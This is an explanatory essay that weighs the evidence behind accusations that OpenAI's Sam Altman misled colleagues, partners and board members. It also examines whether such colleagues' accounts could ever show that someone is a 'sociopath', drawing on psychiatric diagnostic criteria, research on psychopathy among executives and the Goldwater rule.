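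The Amodeis judged Altman's conduct overall much more harshly than a complaint about one meeting would suggest. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which they describe his tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". These are labels too, and the meeting is the sort of incident they would be based on.

In three episodes, those involving GPT-4 Turbo, the attempt to remove Toner and the alleged coup, Altman is said to have cited the opinion of someone who was not present, and that person then contradicted him. The accusers are mostly different people, and the alleged coup dates from 2019 or 2020 while the other two episodes date from 2023, so the similarity between the accounts matters more than any of the adjectives insiders used to describe him.

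### Business partners and staff

Several executives at Microsoft, which gained that veto in 2019, later told the New Yorker that Altman had repeatedly gone back on his word. One said he had "misrepresented, distorted, renegotiated, reneged on agreements". The main example, given by Landymore, is that OpenAI reaffirmed Microsoft as the exclusive provider of its "memoryless" models on the same day in 2026 that it announced a $50 billion deal making Amazon the exclusive reseller of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents.

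A memoryless model keeps nothing from one request to the next. An agent working through a long task has to remember what it has done, so OpenAI could argue that Amazon was selling a different product. Microsoft's executives replied that Frontier depends on models that only Microsoft may provide. Farrow said they saw no way for OpenAI to deliver what it had promised Amazon without breaking the earlier agreement, while the Amazon announcement described plans for a new system that would avoid the conflict. Microsoft signalled that it might sue, and later indicated publicly that it expected OpenAI to respect its legal obligations.

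Nobody disputes that OpenAI made both announcements. But large companies often disagree about exclusivity clauses, and their lawyers usually approve such announcements in advance. The episode is better evidence of how aggressively OpenAI makes deals than of whether Altman lies.

The same applies to an early fundraising idea known inside OpenAI as the "countries plan". Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, said Brockman wanted to set up "a prisoner's dilemma" in which every nation had to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous. An employee named Hedley took this to mean that the company might sell an extremely destructive technology to Vladimir Putin. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, then dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Named witnesses and documents from the time support the story. OpenAI says the plan was one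 of many ideas the company considered. In Clark's account, its main proponent was Brockman, not Altman.

Altman has accepted blame for one episode. In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing employees could lose their vested equity if they broke an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Altman confirmed that the provision existed, but wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's equity and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision and should have, though whether he knew is open to doubt.

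### Before OpenAI

Sutskever wrote in his memo that Y Combinator, which Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour: creating chaos, starting many new projects and pitting people against each other. Under questioning, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, the chief operating officer. He never asked Lightcap about it.

The New Yorker investigation gives its own account of the departure, which Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham disputes. thezvi thinks Graham misdescribed the article and didn't contradict what it actually said. Unlike Sutskever, Graham was in a position to know what happened, so the memo's version is too far removed from the events to count for much against his.

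Molo also asked Altman about Loopt, the location-sharing startup that was his first company. He raised a nearly 15-year-old accusation that Altman had lied about how many people used the app each day. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* says Altman responded to this series of accusations by asking for specific testimony and saying he was unaware of some of them. Company records from the time might show whether the number was wrong, but without them we have only a lawyer's question to go on.

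In the most trivial story, Altman apparently told colleagues in an office that he was a champion table tennis player, then turned out to be one of the worst there. He says it was probably a joke. Farrow told WNYC Studios that the colleagues had taken the claim seriously enough to be struck by how badly he played, and offered the story as an example of how banal the alleged deceptions could be. The colleagues would remember a deadpan joke they had missed in the same way, so the story alone is weak evidence of deception.

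### "I can't change my personality"

After the 2023 firing, the directors held a tense call with Altman and pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call told Farrow and Marantz that he repeatedly said, "This is just so fucked up," and then, "I can't change my personality." According to thezvi, Altman does not recall saying this but does not deny it.

Altman's words do not mention lying, though someone who already believed that he lied habitually would hear a confession. He said them shortly after losing his job, to people who were demanding that he admit to something. He could have meant that he could not stop trying to please everyone, or that he found the demand absurd. The unnamed people on the call can vouch for what he said more easily than for what he meant.

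### Which episodes are best documented?

Marantz found only an accumulation of episodes in the Sutskever memos. He argued that if the memos had contained a simple enough revelation, the public would have heard of it long ago. Farrow said he had never worked on a story quite like it, because so many people who had dealt with Altman made the complaint, yet it was so hard to tie to one event.

The facts are best established for the same-day announcements, the exit agreements and the resignation pact, because OpenAI published the statements or Altman confirmed the essentials, but none of these proves that he lied. The best-documented claim that he said something false concerns GPT-4 Turbo, because Murati testified to her own conversation and checked it with Kwon. The claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements is the next best documented, provided the panel's records show what Toner says they do.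 The claim about the 2019 Microsoft provision comes third and rests on a contract and notes from the time. The stories about Y Combinator, Loopt and table tennis would persuade few people who did not already distrust him.

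## How reliable are the accounts?

OpenAI objected that much of the New Yorker investigation covered events that other outlets had already reported, according to PetaPixel. That objection has little force, since earlier coverage doesn't make an event less likely to have happened. OpenAI's complaints about anonymous claims, selective anecdotes and people with agendas matter more.

The board member, the Microsoft executives and the person who accused Altman of lying about the WilmerHale briefings are all unnamed, but the best-documented episodes don't depend on them. Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever have all given sworn evidence under their own names. Without the anonymous quotations, the case that Altman misled colleagues would remain largely intact. But there would be no known source for the word "sociopath", because Swartz's remark also comes from an unnamed friend.

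An article's selection of anecdotes can distort them, and Paul Graham of Y Combinator says this happened with one about Altman. The New Yorker reported, in a passage that Daring Fireball reproduces, that Graham had told colleagues "Sam had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied on X that he remembered a partner telling him that some partners, himself included, had been unhappy with how Altman ran Y Combinator. Altman had told Graham that all the partners were happy, so Graham said Altman was either out of touch or lying. He added that Altman's successor had given him the same assurance and had also been mistaken.

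If Graham remembers correctly, a remark that allowed for an innocent explanation had become a flat accusation by the time it was printed. But he may have said harsher things on another occasion. The magazine based its wider account of the departure on several founders and partners, as well as documents from the time. Gruber noticed that Graham, despite his objections, never wrote that Altman was honest. Readers can compare the two versions only because Graham is well known and answered publicly.

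### Who has a stake?

Four of Altman's best-known critics run companies that compete with OpenAI.

| Critic | Company | Date of the complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, founded in 2021 | Notes from his time at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 |
| Mira Murati | Thinking Machines Lab, launched in 2025 | A document from September 2022 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 | Memos from autumn 2023 |
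| Elon Musk | xAI, founded in 2023 | A lawsuit first filed in 2024 |

Amodei, Murati and Sutskever wrote down their complaints before they had companies of their own, so commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for the complaints, though it could affect how they tell the story now. They may also have had ambitions inside OpenAI. According to Sutskever, Amodei wanted to run its research, and Murati became interim chief executive when the board dismissed Altman.

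Musk already had a competing company, xAI, when he sued. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that OpenAI calls his case sour grapes and says he wants to slow OpenAI down to help xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. But he left OpenAI's board in 2018, and none of the accounts of the main episodes depends on what he says. His lawyers did choose which questions to ask the witnesses who described those episodes.

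Toner and McCauley have no known financial stake. They held no equity in OpenAI and do not run AI companies. But they lost their board seats when Altman returned, and anyone who made such an unpopular decision would want people to think it was right. Carroll Wainwright, a former OpenAI researcher, is another named critic who does not run a rival company. According to PetaPixel, he said that Altman "sets up structures that, on paper, constrain him in the future" and then removes them once they begin to constrain him.

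Money also gives people reasons to protect Altman. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified at the trial, acknowledged under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to American Bazaar (2026). Sutskever said in his 2025 deposition that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, so he could lose money if his testimony damaged the company. He and Murati had also signed the staff letter that helped bring Altman back. Sutskever testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed.

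Some of the more persuasive unnamed critics are investors who backed Altman, since an investor in OpenAI has little to gain from inventing reasons to distrust its chief executive. Farrow told The Verge that several of them, including some who had played a key role in his return, gave Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 and now see the problem as a stable trait. One complained that nobody had taken Altman "out behind the woodshed" to the extent necessary. Another put him near the bottom of the list of people who should build artificial general intelligence, but not last, which is where several other sources put Musk.

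The insiders may have spoken up for financial reasons. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, suggested that OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic, so investors and employees worried about their equity, became more open to replacing Altman, and told journalists things they had previously kept to themselves. Wright called this speculation. Even if he is right, it explains the timing of the criticisms better than their content, because people can hold back a true story for years while the share price is rising.

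### Why insiders speak anonymously

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. That month, the news site Vox exposed an exit agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. They could lose their vested equity if they refused to sign or broke the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he said the equity he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

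After the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. This happened several months before Farrow and Marantz began their reporting. The terms therefore help explain why so few people spoke publicly around the 2023 firing, but they are a weaker explanation for anonymity in 2026.

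By then, the more likely worry was business. Altman has invested in many companies, first through Y Combinator and then personally, and people who work in Silicon Valley may need money or a job from someone close to him. Farrow told The Verge that the silence was "a lot of cowardice", since many of these people were rich or well connected and had much less to lose than the national security whistleblowers he had interviewed for other stories. He also pointed out that no federal statute protected AI company employees who disclosed safety concerns.

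An executive may ask for anonymity out of fear of losing a deal, so the request is not a sign of lying. But anonymity also lets people exaggerate without risking their reputations. This is a bigger problem for a label like "sociopath" than for an account of an incident, because reporters can check an incident against documents or ask someone else who was in the room.

### The rumours the reporters rejected

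Farrow and Marantz turned down damaging material. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he had received close to a dozen calls about Altman's private life from government officials, people at investment firms and rivals. He also said Musk's intermediaries, some of whom Musk paid, were pushing dossiers. Musk declined to be interviewed, though Farrow said intermediaries had responded to some of the points.

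After months of checking, Farrow said on the radio that the claims appeared to be untrue. He was more careful on Decoder, saying that he had found no corroboration and that it was not his job to declare that something had come to nothing. Reporters who only wanted to hurt Altman could easily have used the claims against him. Farrow and his colleague instead described how Altman's rivals were spreading them, which counts in favour of their judgment on the allegations they did print.

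### How much do several accounts add?

The independence of the accounts matters more than the number of witnesses, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 10 (a probability of about 9%) that a chief executive has a pattern of deceiving colleagues. Suppose also that a colleague is three times as likely to give a damning account if the pattern is real than if it is not. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, each independent account triples the odds.

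If the odds start at 1 to 10 and each independent account triples them, five accounts raise them 243-fold, to about 24 to 1. If all five people are repeating one source, they count as one account, and the odds rise only to 3 to 10.

| Independent sources behind the five accounts | Odds of a real pattern | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 10 | 23% |
| 2 | 9 to 10 | 47% |
| 3 | 27 to 10 | 73% |
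| 4 | 81 to 10 | 89% |
| 5 | 243 to 10 | 96% |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much more likely a damning account is when the accusation is true. The calculation also concerns deception, not whether anyone is a sociopath. The result depends on the quality of the witnesses. If grudges and rivalry mean that each account is only one and a half times more likely when the pattern is real, five independent accounts bring the odds to about 7.6 to 10, still less than even.

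The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the five because they were hostile. Reporters who interview more than 100 people could find five critics of almost any chief executive. Farrow said that a majority of the people he and Marantz interviewed could not rely on what Altman told them. That is more informative than a handful of quotations, although the two reporters chose whom to approach. The calculation should also include accounts from people who found Altman reliable, which lower the odds.

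Altman's critics are not all independent of one another. According to Reuters (2026), Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". When Sutskever learned about an episode from Murati, their two accounts of it are close to a single source. The independent directors then read Sutskever's memo and compared notes before they voted.

The Amodeis are a better second source. They left OpenAI about three years before the 2023 firing, so the Sutskever memos cannot have influenced the notes Dario kept while he was there. The Microsoft executives knew Altman mainly as the other side in a business deal, so they had a different view of him and a different grievance. It is probably too strict to count the people behind the 2023 firing as one group, the Amodeis as another and Microsoft as a third, since Toner and Murati each described separate dealings of their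 own with Altman. Even so, three groups would bring the illustrative odds to 27 to 10. That would be good reason to suspect a pattern, but it would leave a substantial chance that Altman was not trying to deceive anyone on the board, as he says.

### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale was much better placed than any journalist to settle the matter, because OpenAI gave it access to the company's documents and people. Farrow told The Verge that the directors who fired Altman had demanded an investigation as a condition of leaving the board. According to OpenAI (2023), two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the firm and oversaw the investigation. Farrow said Altman had helped install both of them, so a finding that he should not have returned would have been awkward for them as well.

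The summary that OpenAI released in March 2024 is only about 800 words long. According to it, WilmerHale found that the old board's announcement gave an accurate account of its decision, meaning that the directors did fire Altman because they thought he had not been candid with them. WilmerHale did not necessarily agree with them about his candour. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", but he could still have misled the board if the lawyers thought the directors could reasonably have kept him anyway.

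Farrow said that he and Marantz had confirmed that WilmerHale delivered its findings only in oral briefings. He contrasted this with the firm's investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. But OODA Loop (2024) wrote at the time that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. Journalists may have assumed that a months-long investigation ended in a document. OpenAI's announcement mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report.

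Keeping findings oral can be an ordinary legal precaution, because an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to demand a written report. Musk had first sued OpenAI eight days before the company announced the outcome. But the lack of a written report is a disadvantage for everyone else, including Altman, who has no document to prove that WilmerHale cleared him of lying, if it did.

The scope of WilmerHale's review is also in dispute. OpenAI said the firm examined the management and governance issues people had raised with the old board, and others the firm identified itself. thezvi, summarising the New Yorker investigation, wrote that the review focused on narrow claims of possible criminality and was "mostly fake". Some directors told the magazine that continuing doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

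The trial in Musk's lawsuit in the spring of 2026 was a different kind of check on the accounts, because Murati, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Altman all testified under penalty of perjury. But the case ended when the jury found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to DW. The court therefore never decided which witnesses were right.

### Could Altman sue over the word?

US defamation law makes it hard for a famous person to win damages over a word like "sociopath". A court would first ask whether the statement asserts something that evidence could prove false. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that adding "in my opinion" does not protect an accusation that implies false facts, using the example of calling someone a liar. Insults and obvious exaggeration remain protected.

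*Weyrich v. New Republic* (2001) is a close comparison. A magazine article said that the conservative activist Paul Weyrich suffered bouts of "paranoia". A federal appeals court held that he could not sue over the word because the magazine had used it in its popular sense, not as a diagnosis. But the court let him pursue claims about some of the article's anecdotes, because those made factual claims about events.

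By the same reasoning, a judge would probably treat "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" as opinion. But a court could decide whether Altman misreported a lawyer's advice about GPT-4 Turbo.

Altman would almost certainly also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and extended it to public figures, as Altman would almost certainly be considered, in *Curtis Publishing v. Butts* (1967). Careless reporting is not enough under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), which requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth of what it printed. Public figures do occasionally win, as Senator Barry Goldwater did in *Goldwater v. Ginzburg* (1969), but actual malice would be hard to prove against a magazine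 that spent 18 months on a story and printed its subject's denials.

The law protects some false statements so that people can criticise the powerful without fearing a ruinous lawsuit. A decision by Altman not to sue would therefore be very weak evidence that the accounts are true.

### What other readers thought of the article

Readers who already had firm opinions of Altman tended to keep them. Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, praised the "strong reporting" and said it vindicated concerns he had been raising for years. Reece, in *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, called it a rehash of the old board's "not consistently candid" argument, full of personality quirks and office drama. He thought the reporters were so intent on finding flaws in Altman that they neglected what AI was doing to the economy and society. Reece had published his own essay on Altman the year before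 and wrote that he had still seen nothing to convince him he was wrong.

Reece is right that the outline of the story was old. Hagey and Hao had both written books covering much of the same history, and Wright said that the main story had long been evident. But the New Yorker investigation added evidence, including details from the Amodei notes. As Wright noted, the article is "massively documented" but also contains "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity.

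The more useful assessments came from readers who conceded points against their own view. Gruber thought the article "meticulously researched and sourced", even though he found it inconclusive on Altman's honesty. thezvi, who already distrusted Altman, judged it mostly fair but placed it in the "make it look suspicious" school of journalism. He would have cut some material and thought the framing was at times more of a "gotcha" than he would like. He also concluded that Altman's version of the falling-out with Musk was more accurate than Musk's.

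## What does "sociopath" mean, and can colleagues' accounts establish it?

Even if every story about Altman's dishonesty were true, a psychiatrist could not diagnose him as a sociopath. Neither of the two standard manuals of mental disorders, the American Psychiatric Association's DSM and the World Health Organization's ICD, recognises sociopathy or psychopathy as a disorder, according to Change Direction's *Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)*. The closest diagnosis is antisocial personality disorder. Psychologists also study psychopathy as a set of traits that people have to different degrees. Both have strict evidence requirements, and people rarely learn most of the required facts about someone by working with them.

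### Where the word came from

German psychiatrists coined "psychopathic" in the nineteenth century for mental disorder in general. By the early twentieth century, doctors were applying it to almost anyone who violated legal or moral expectations. *The wondrous eyes of a new technology*, a history of early brain-wave research on delinquents, quotes a complaint from a 1923 symposium that the concept was "a wastebasket into which all sorts of things have been thrown". Benjamin Karpman, the psychiatrist who initiated the symposium, said in 1948 that psychopathy had become so diluted that only a myth remained.

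Karl Birnbaum suggested the word "sociopath" in 1909 as an attempt at a clearer term, and the American psychologist George Partridge popularised it around 1930. It emphasised a pervasive failure to follow social norms in ways that could harm others.

The first edition of the DSM, in 1952, had a category called "sociopathic personality disturbance". *What should be done with antisocial personality disorder in the new edition* describes one of its entries, "antisocial reaction", as the forerunner of today's antisocial personality disorder. The category also covered "sexual deviation", which then included homosexuality and transvestism as well as paedophilia and sexual sadism, according to *A brief unstructured literature review on the history of paraphilias*. A psychiatrist in the 1950s could therefore have classified a gay man who had never deceived or hurt anyone as "sociopathic".

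The American Psychiatric Association replaced the name with "antisocial personality" in 1968. In 1980 the third edition of the DSM introduced much more precise descriptions of disorders. *The Endurance of Uncertainty*, a history of antisociality in British psychiatry, recounts that these descriptions appealed to British doctors who wanted specific standards for contested conditions.

The public kept using "sociopath" after psychiatrists stopped. The DSM's current text, parts of which BPDFamily reproduces, mentions sociopathy only as another name for the pattern it calls antisocial personality disorder. So when Futurism wrote that a board member had alleged Altman was literally a sociopath, the word could only have had its everyday meaning.

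### How do psychiatrists diagnose antisocial personality disorder?

The criteria, set out in the American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Antisocial Personality Disorder* (2013), start with a pervasive pattern of disregarding and violating other people's rights since the age of 15. The person must show at least three of these seven signs:

- Repeatedly breaking the law in ways that could lead to arrest.
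- Deceitfulness, such as repeated lying, using aliases, or conning people for profit or pleasure.
- Impulsivity or failure to plan ahead.
- Irritability and aggressiveness, with repeated fights or assaults.
- Reckless disregard for their own safety or other people's.
- Consistent irresponsibility about work or debts.
- Lack of remorse, meaning indifference to having hurt, mistreated or stolen from someone, or making excuses for it.

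The person must also be at least 18, with evidence of conduct disorder that began before age 15. Conduct disorder is a childhood diagnosis for a persistent pattern of behaviour such as attacking people or animals, destroying property, stealing, or seriously breaking rules. The adult diagnosis also requires that the antisocial behaviour not occur only during schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

There are 99 ways to have at least three of the seven signs, and 42 of them do not include deceitfulness, so a person can have the disorder without being a habitual liar. Two people can both qualify without sharing any signs. Habitual lying without any of the other signs is not enough to qualify.

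Colleagues can help least with the childhood requirement. A psychiatrist can ask the patient and his parents about it, or look at school and police records. A colleague who first met him when he was over 30 will usually know nothing about how he behaved at 13. Without evidence from childhood, a psychiatrist cannot make the diagnosis, however badly the person has behaved as an adult.

Colleagues also see only part of someone's adult life. Gary explains in *Antisocial Personality Disorder*, a clinical guide last updated in May 2026, that a diagnosis requires a pervasive pattern across different contexts, and that isolated criminal acts are not enough. A man who misleads his directors might be honest with his family and friends, in which case the directors would not have observed a personality disorder, even if they found him impossible to work with.

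Some features of the disorder are also common in people who do not have it. The Merck Manual's *Antisocial Personality Disorder (ASPD)* describes patients who may be charming, talkative and self-assured. Many people who raise money for a living also have these traits.

*Why Do They Do It?*, a 2025 review, reports estimates that the disorder affects roughly 1–4% of the general population and 50–80% of people in prisons and forensic settings. The gap is partly because several of the seven diagnostic signs are things people get arrested for.

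### How do psychologists measure psychopathy?

Psychopathy overlaps with antisocial personality disorder but covers more of a person's emotions and manner. The best-known measure is the revised Psychopathy Checklist, or PCL-R, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed mainly through work with prisoners. According to *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), an assessor interviews the person, studies the case history, and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it applies, giving a total from 0 to 40.

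| Group of items | What the assessor scores | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, conning or manipulating people | 8 |
| Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, refusing responsibility for one's actions | 8 |
| Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic long-term goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
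| Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of a release from prison, committing many kinds of crime | 10 |
| In no group | Promiscuity, many short-term relationships | 4 |

Researchers commonly treat a score of 30 or more as psychopathy. Even in prison, male offenders average about 22, and only about 15% reach 30.

Only two of the 20 items are about lying and manipulation, so they can contribute at most four points. Someone with the maximum score on every interpersonal and affective item would be a charming, grandiose liar with no remorse or empathy, which is more or less what people mean by a sociopath. That person would still have only 16 points. The other 14 needed to reach 30 would have to come from items such as impulsivity, promiscuity and juvenile delinquency.

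Babiak and colleagues also write that people may be manipulative, callous or irresponsible without being psychopaths, because psychopathy requires high levels of all four groups of traits, over a long time and in many contexts. The board member's remark describes far less than that.

Other researchers give crime a smaller role. In workplace studies, they typically look for boldness, impulsivity and meanness at levels too low for a clinical diagnosis, according to Iowa State University (2018). This is closer to the everyday idea of a ruthless boss. But traits at that level vary by degree, so researchers can say that one manager is more psychopathic than another without calling either a psychopath.

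### Are psychopaths common among executives?

Only weak evidence supports several widely repeated figures that suggest psychopathy is very common among chief executives. If it were very common, a colleague's suspicion about one of them would be more likely to be right.

The study by Babiak and colleagues is the most careful of the early ones. Paul Babiak was a consultant to seven companies in the United States, ranging from 150 people to more than 40,000. He scored 203 managers and professionals whom their employers had picked for management training, among them 21 chief executives, presidents and division presidents. He based the scores on meeting them, watching them with their teams, and talking to their bosses, peers and subordinates. He left out two items about criminal history that did not apply and scaled up the scores from the rest.

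Most participants had hardly any psychopathic traits. The average score was 3.64, and 80% scored between 0 and 3. But eight people, or 3.9%, reached 30, including one who scored 34. To compare the group with the general public, the researchers converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist. On that version, the corporate group's average was slightly lower than that of a large community sample, but 5.9% of the corporate group reached the level some researchers call possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2% of the community sample.

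That is the origin of the claim that about 4% of executives are psychopaths. Because the percentage is based on only eight people, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8% even if the 203 had been a random sample, which they were not. Babiak alone scored them, although he discussed some scores with Hare. The paper acknowledges both problems.

The claim that one in five executives is a psychopath has a weaker basis. It comes from a study of 261 supply chain professionals by Nathan Brooks, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues. They found clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits in 21%, the Australian Psychological Society reported. In 2017, a journal retracted a review paper containing the one-in-five figure. The paper's senior author, Katarina Fritzon, told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had accidentally paraphrased another student's dissertation, so the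 retraction does not show that the data were wrong. But supply chain professionals are not a good sample of chief executives, and a rate similar to that in prisons is a reason to doubt the measure.

A researcher writing in Fortune (2021) said that 12% of senior corporate leaders displayed "a range of psychopathic traits", which sounds like a looser standard than a score of 30 on Hare's checklist. Different definitions may explain much of the gap between the estimates of 4%, 12% and 21%.

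The best summary of the older research is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled 92 independent samples from earlier studies. It found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, slightly less effective as leaders, and moderately less likely to lead by inspiring and developing the people under them. The researchers concluded that concern about psychopathic leaders may be overblown. Credé said there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

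Psychopathic tendencies went with slightly better leadership ratings for men but worse ones for women. Landay and Harms saw a double standard, in which people tolerate behaviour in men that they punish in women. They also cautioned that bad behaviour by a business leader does not by itself justify calling that leader a psychopath.

The weak correlation in the meta-analysis is compatible with Babiak's eight high scorers. A correlation describes the tendency across a whole sample, and a few extreme scores barely change it. So executives could be ordinary on average even if a few more of them than usual score very high. Nobody has tested a large random sample of chief executives, who would have little reason to agree to take part.

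Günter Stahl, Milda Zilinskaite and Stephan Döring took the opposite approach and chose six chief executives known for their part in major corporate scandals. They included Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, and courts had convicted all but Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers. All six scored above the population average on Hare's checklist, but none reached the threshold for psychopathy, according to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* (2022). The researchers found no evidence of similar behaviour in the men's childhood or adolescence, and their "dark" tendencies seemed limited to work. All six companies had weak internal controls and badly designed incentives.

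Six people cannot tell us much about executives in general, and childhood records may be too patchy to show whether someone got into trouble. But these were extreme cases, and if the men who ran Enron and WorldCom fell short of the threshold, stories of even very serious dishonesty in business are a poor way to identify psychopaths.

In newer research on these traits at work, Lenke Roth and Ute-Christine Klehe pooled 166 samples with 49,350 psychopathy scores, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*. People with higher scores tended to perform their tasks worse, help colleagues less and harm their organisations more, for instance through bullying or sabotage. Most of this was due to "secondary" psychopathy, which involves impulsivity and hostility. The link was weaker for "primary" psychopathy, the cold and calculating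 kind people usually mean when they call a successful executive a psychopath.

### How accurate are informant reports?

When someone describes the personality of a person they know, psychologists call the description an informant report. They take such reports seriously, especially when the subject may be a liar. The DSM recommends getting information from other people when assessing antisocial personality disorder, because deceit is central to the disorder and so the patient's own account may be unreliable.

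Informants are useful but fallible. When researchers ask people and their acquaintances about the same symptoms of personality disorder, the answers usually agree only modestly. Sometimes the acquaintance is right because the person doesn't see their own faults or hides them, but an acquaintance may also have a grudge or have seen the person in only one unusual setting.

Babiak and colleagues provide some evidence that coworkers notice both the strengths and the weaknesses that accompany psychopathic traits. For about two-thirds of the participants, they had 360-degree feedback, which consisted of anonymous ratings from five to ten people who worked with each participant. Higher psychopathy scores went with much lower ratings as a team player (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship) and lower ratings for management style (−0.49), but somewhat higher ratings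 for communication (0.33) and strategic thinking (0.30).

These correlations probably overstate how perceptive the coworkers were. Babiak had talked to participants' bosses, peers and subordinates before he scored the checklist, so some of the same people's opinions may have influenced both his scores and the coworkers' ratings. The participants also usually chose their own raters. The raters answered questions about specific behaviour, such as whether a colleague treated others with respect, not about whether the colleague was a psychopath.

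The accounts of Altman differ from questionnaire answers in an important way, because everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, including people with nothing bad to report, whereas a source in an interview naturally dwells on whatever was most memorable. Coworkers can also see that someone broke a promise, but they have to infer that he felt no remorse. That inference can be wrong because a person who hides his feelings at work can look exactly like one who has none.

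Karen Landay, who led the 2019 meta-analysis, recommends talking to a manager's peers, subordinates and supervisors before promoting him, instead of relying on quarterly results. For that purpose, it matters how he treats people, not whether he has a disorder, so colleagues can help a great deal even if they are unreliable at diagnosis.

### How often would a colleague's suspicion be right?

Even fairly perceptive colleagues will often be wrong about a rare condition. Suppose 4% of 1,000 hypothetical people have a particular personality disorder, and colleagues flag 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. They would flag 128 people, of whom 32 have the disorder.

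| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Of the 128 people whom colleagues flag, only 32, or one in four, have the condition. The colleagues in this example are decent judges, but so many people don't have the condition that mistakes about 10% of them outnumber the correct flags. A flag is still informative, since it raises the probability that someone has the condition from 4% to 25%.

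The result depends heavily on how common the condition is, so the disputed figures for executives matter. A person flagged by the same colleagues would have the condition 7% of the time if the true rate were 1%, 52% of the time if it were 12%, and 68% of the time if it were 21%. A remark like the board member's will therefore be far more convincing to someone who believes the most alarming headlines about executives than to someone who believes the meta-analysis.

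The real error rate may be higher than 10%. Colleagues in the example make a considered judgment about a defined condition, but in real life people call someone a sociopath because he fired them or was cold to a friend. If colleagues wrongly flagged 20% of healthy people instead of 10%, the chance that a flagged person had the condition would fall from 25% to 14%.

### The Goldwater rule

American psychiatrists have a rule against diagnosing public figures from a distance, adopted because of a 1964 survey by Fact magazine. The magazine asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not. Shortly before the election, Fact published a special issue on his mind that included comments from psychiatrists who had never examined him, some of whom offered diagnoses.

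Goldwater lost the election and sued the magazine and its editor, Ralph Ginzburg, for libel. A jury awarded him $1 in compensation and $75,000 in punitive damages, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in 1969. The tiny compensation suggests that the jury wanted to punish the publisher more than to compensate Goldwater.

In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater rule, which bars psychiatrists from offering a professional opinion on a public figure unless they have examined that person and have permission to discuss the results. According to *The Ethics of APA's Goldwater Rule* (2016), the association wants the public to see psychiatry as scientific and credible, and does not want its members to use diagnoses as political weapons.

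Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) argue in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule is outdated. It assumes that a psychiatrist needs to examine someone to form a sound opinion, but research has cast doubt on the validity of unstructured interviews, and clinicians have the same biases as other people. Informant reports and the record of someone's life can also be valid evidence, and both are plentiful for public figures. Lilienfeld told Emory University (2017) that a direct examination is often unnecessary if one compiles other valid sources of information. He and his colleagues think that psychologists with the right expertise may occasionally have a duty to inform the public, with appropriate caveats.

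This is a good argument against treating an interview as essential, but it only partly answers the association's case for the rule. Psychiatrists could be fairly accurate from a distance and still damage their profession by diagnosing politicians they dislike. In *Goldwater Rule* (2017), a reply to commentators, Lilienfeld and his colleagues accepted that psychologists should usually refrain from diagnosing public figures from a distance.

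Davis, in a commentary on their argument, gives an example of remote diagnosis. James Parkinson's 1817 description of the disease now named after him included a case he had seen only from across the street. A personality disorder is harder to observe from a distance than a tremor or a shuffling walk, because it is a pattern over many years and partly a matter of what someone feels.

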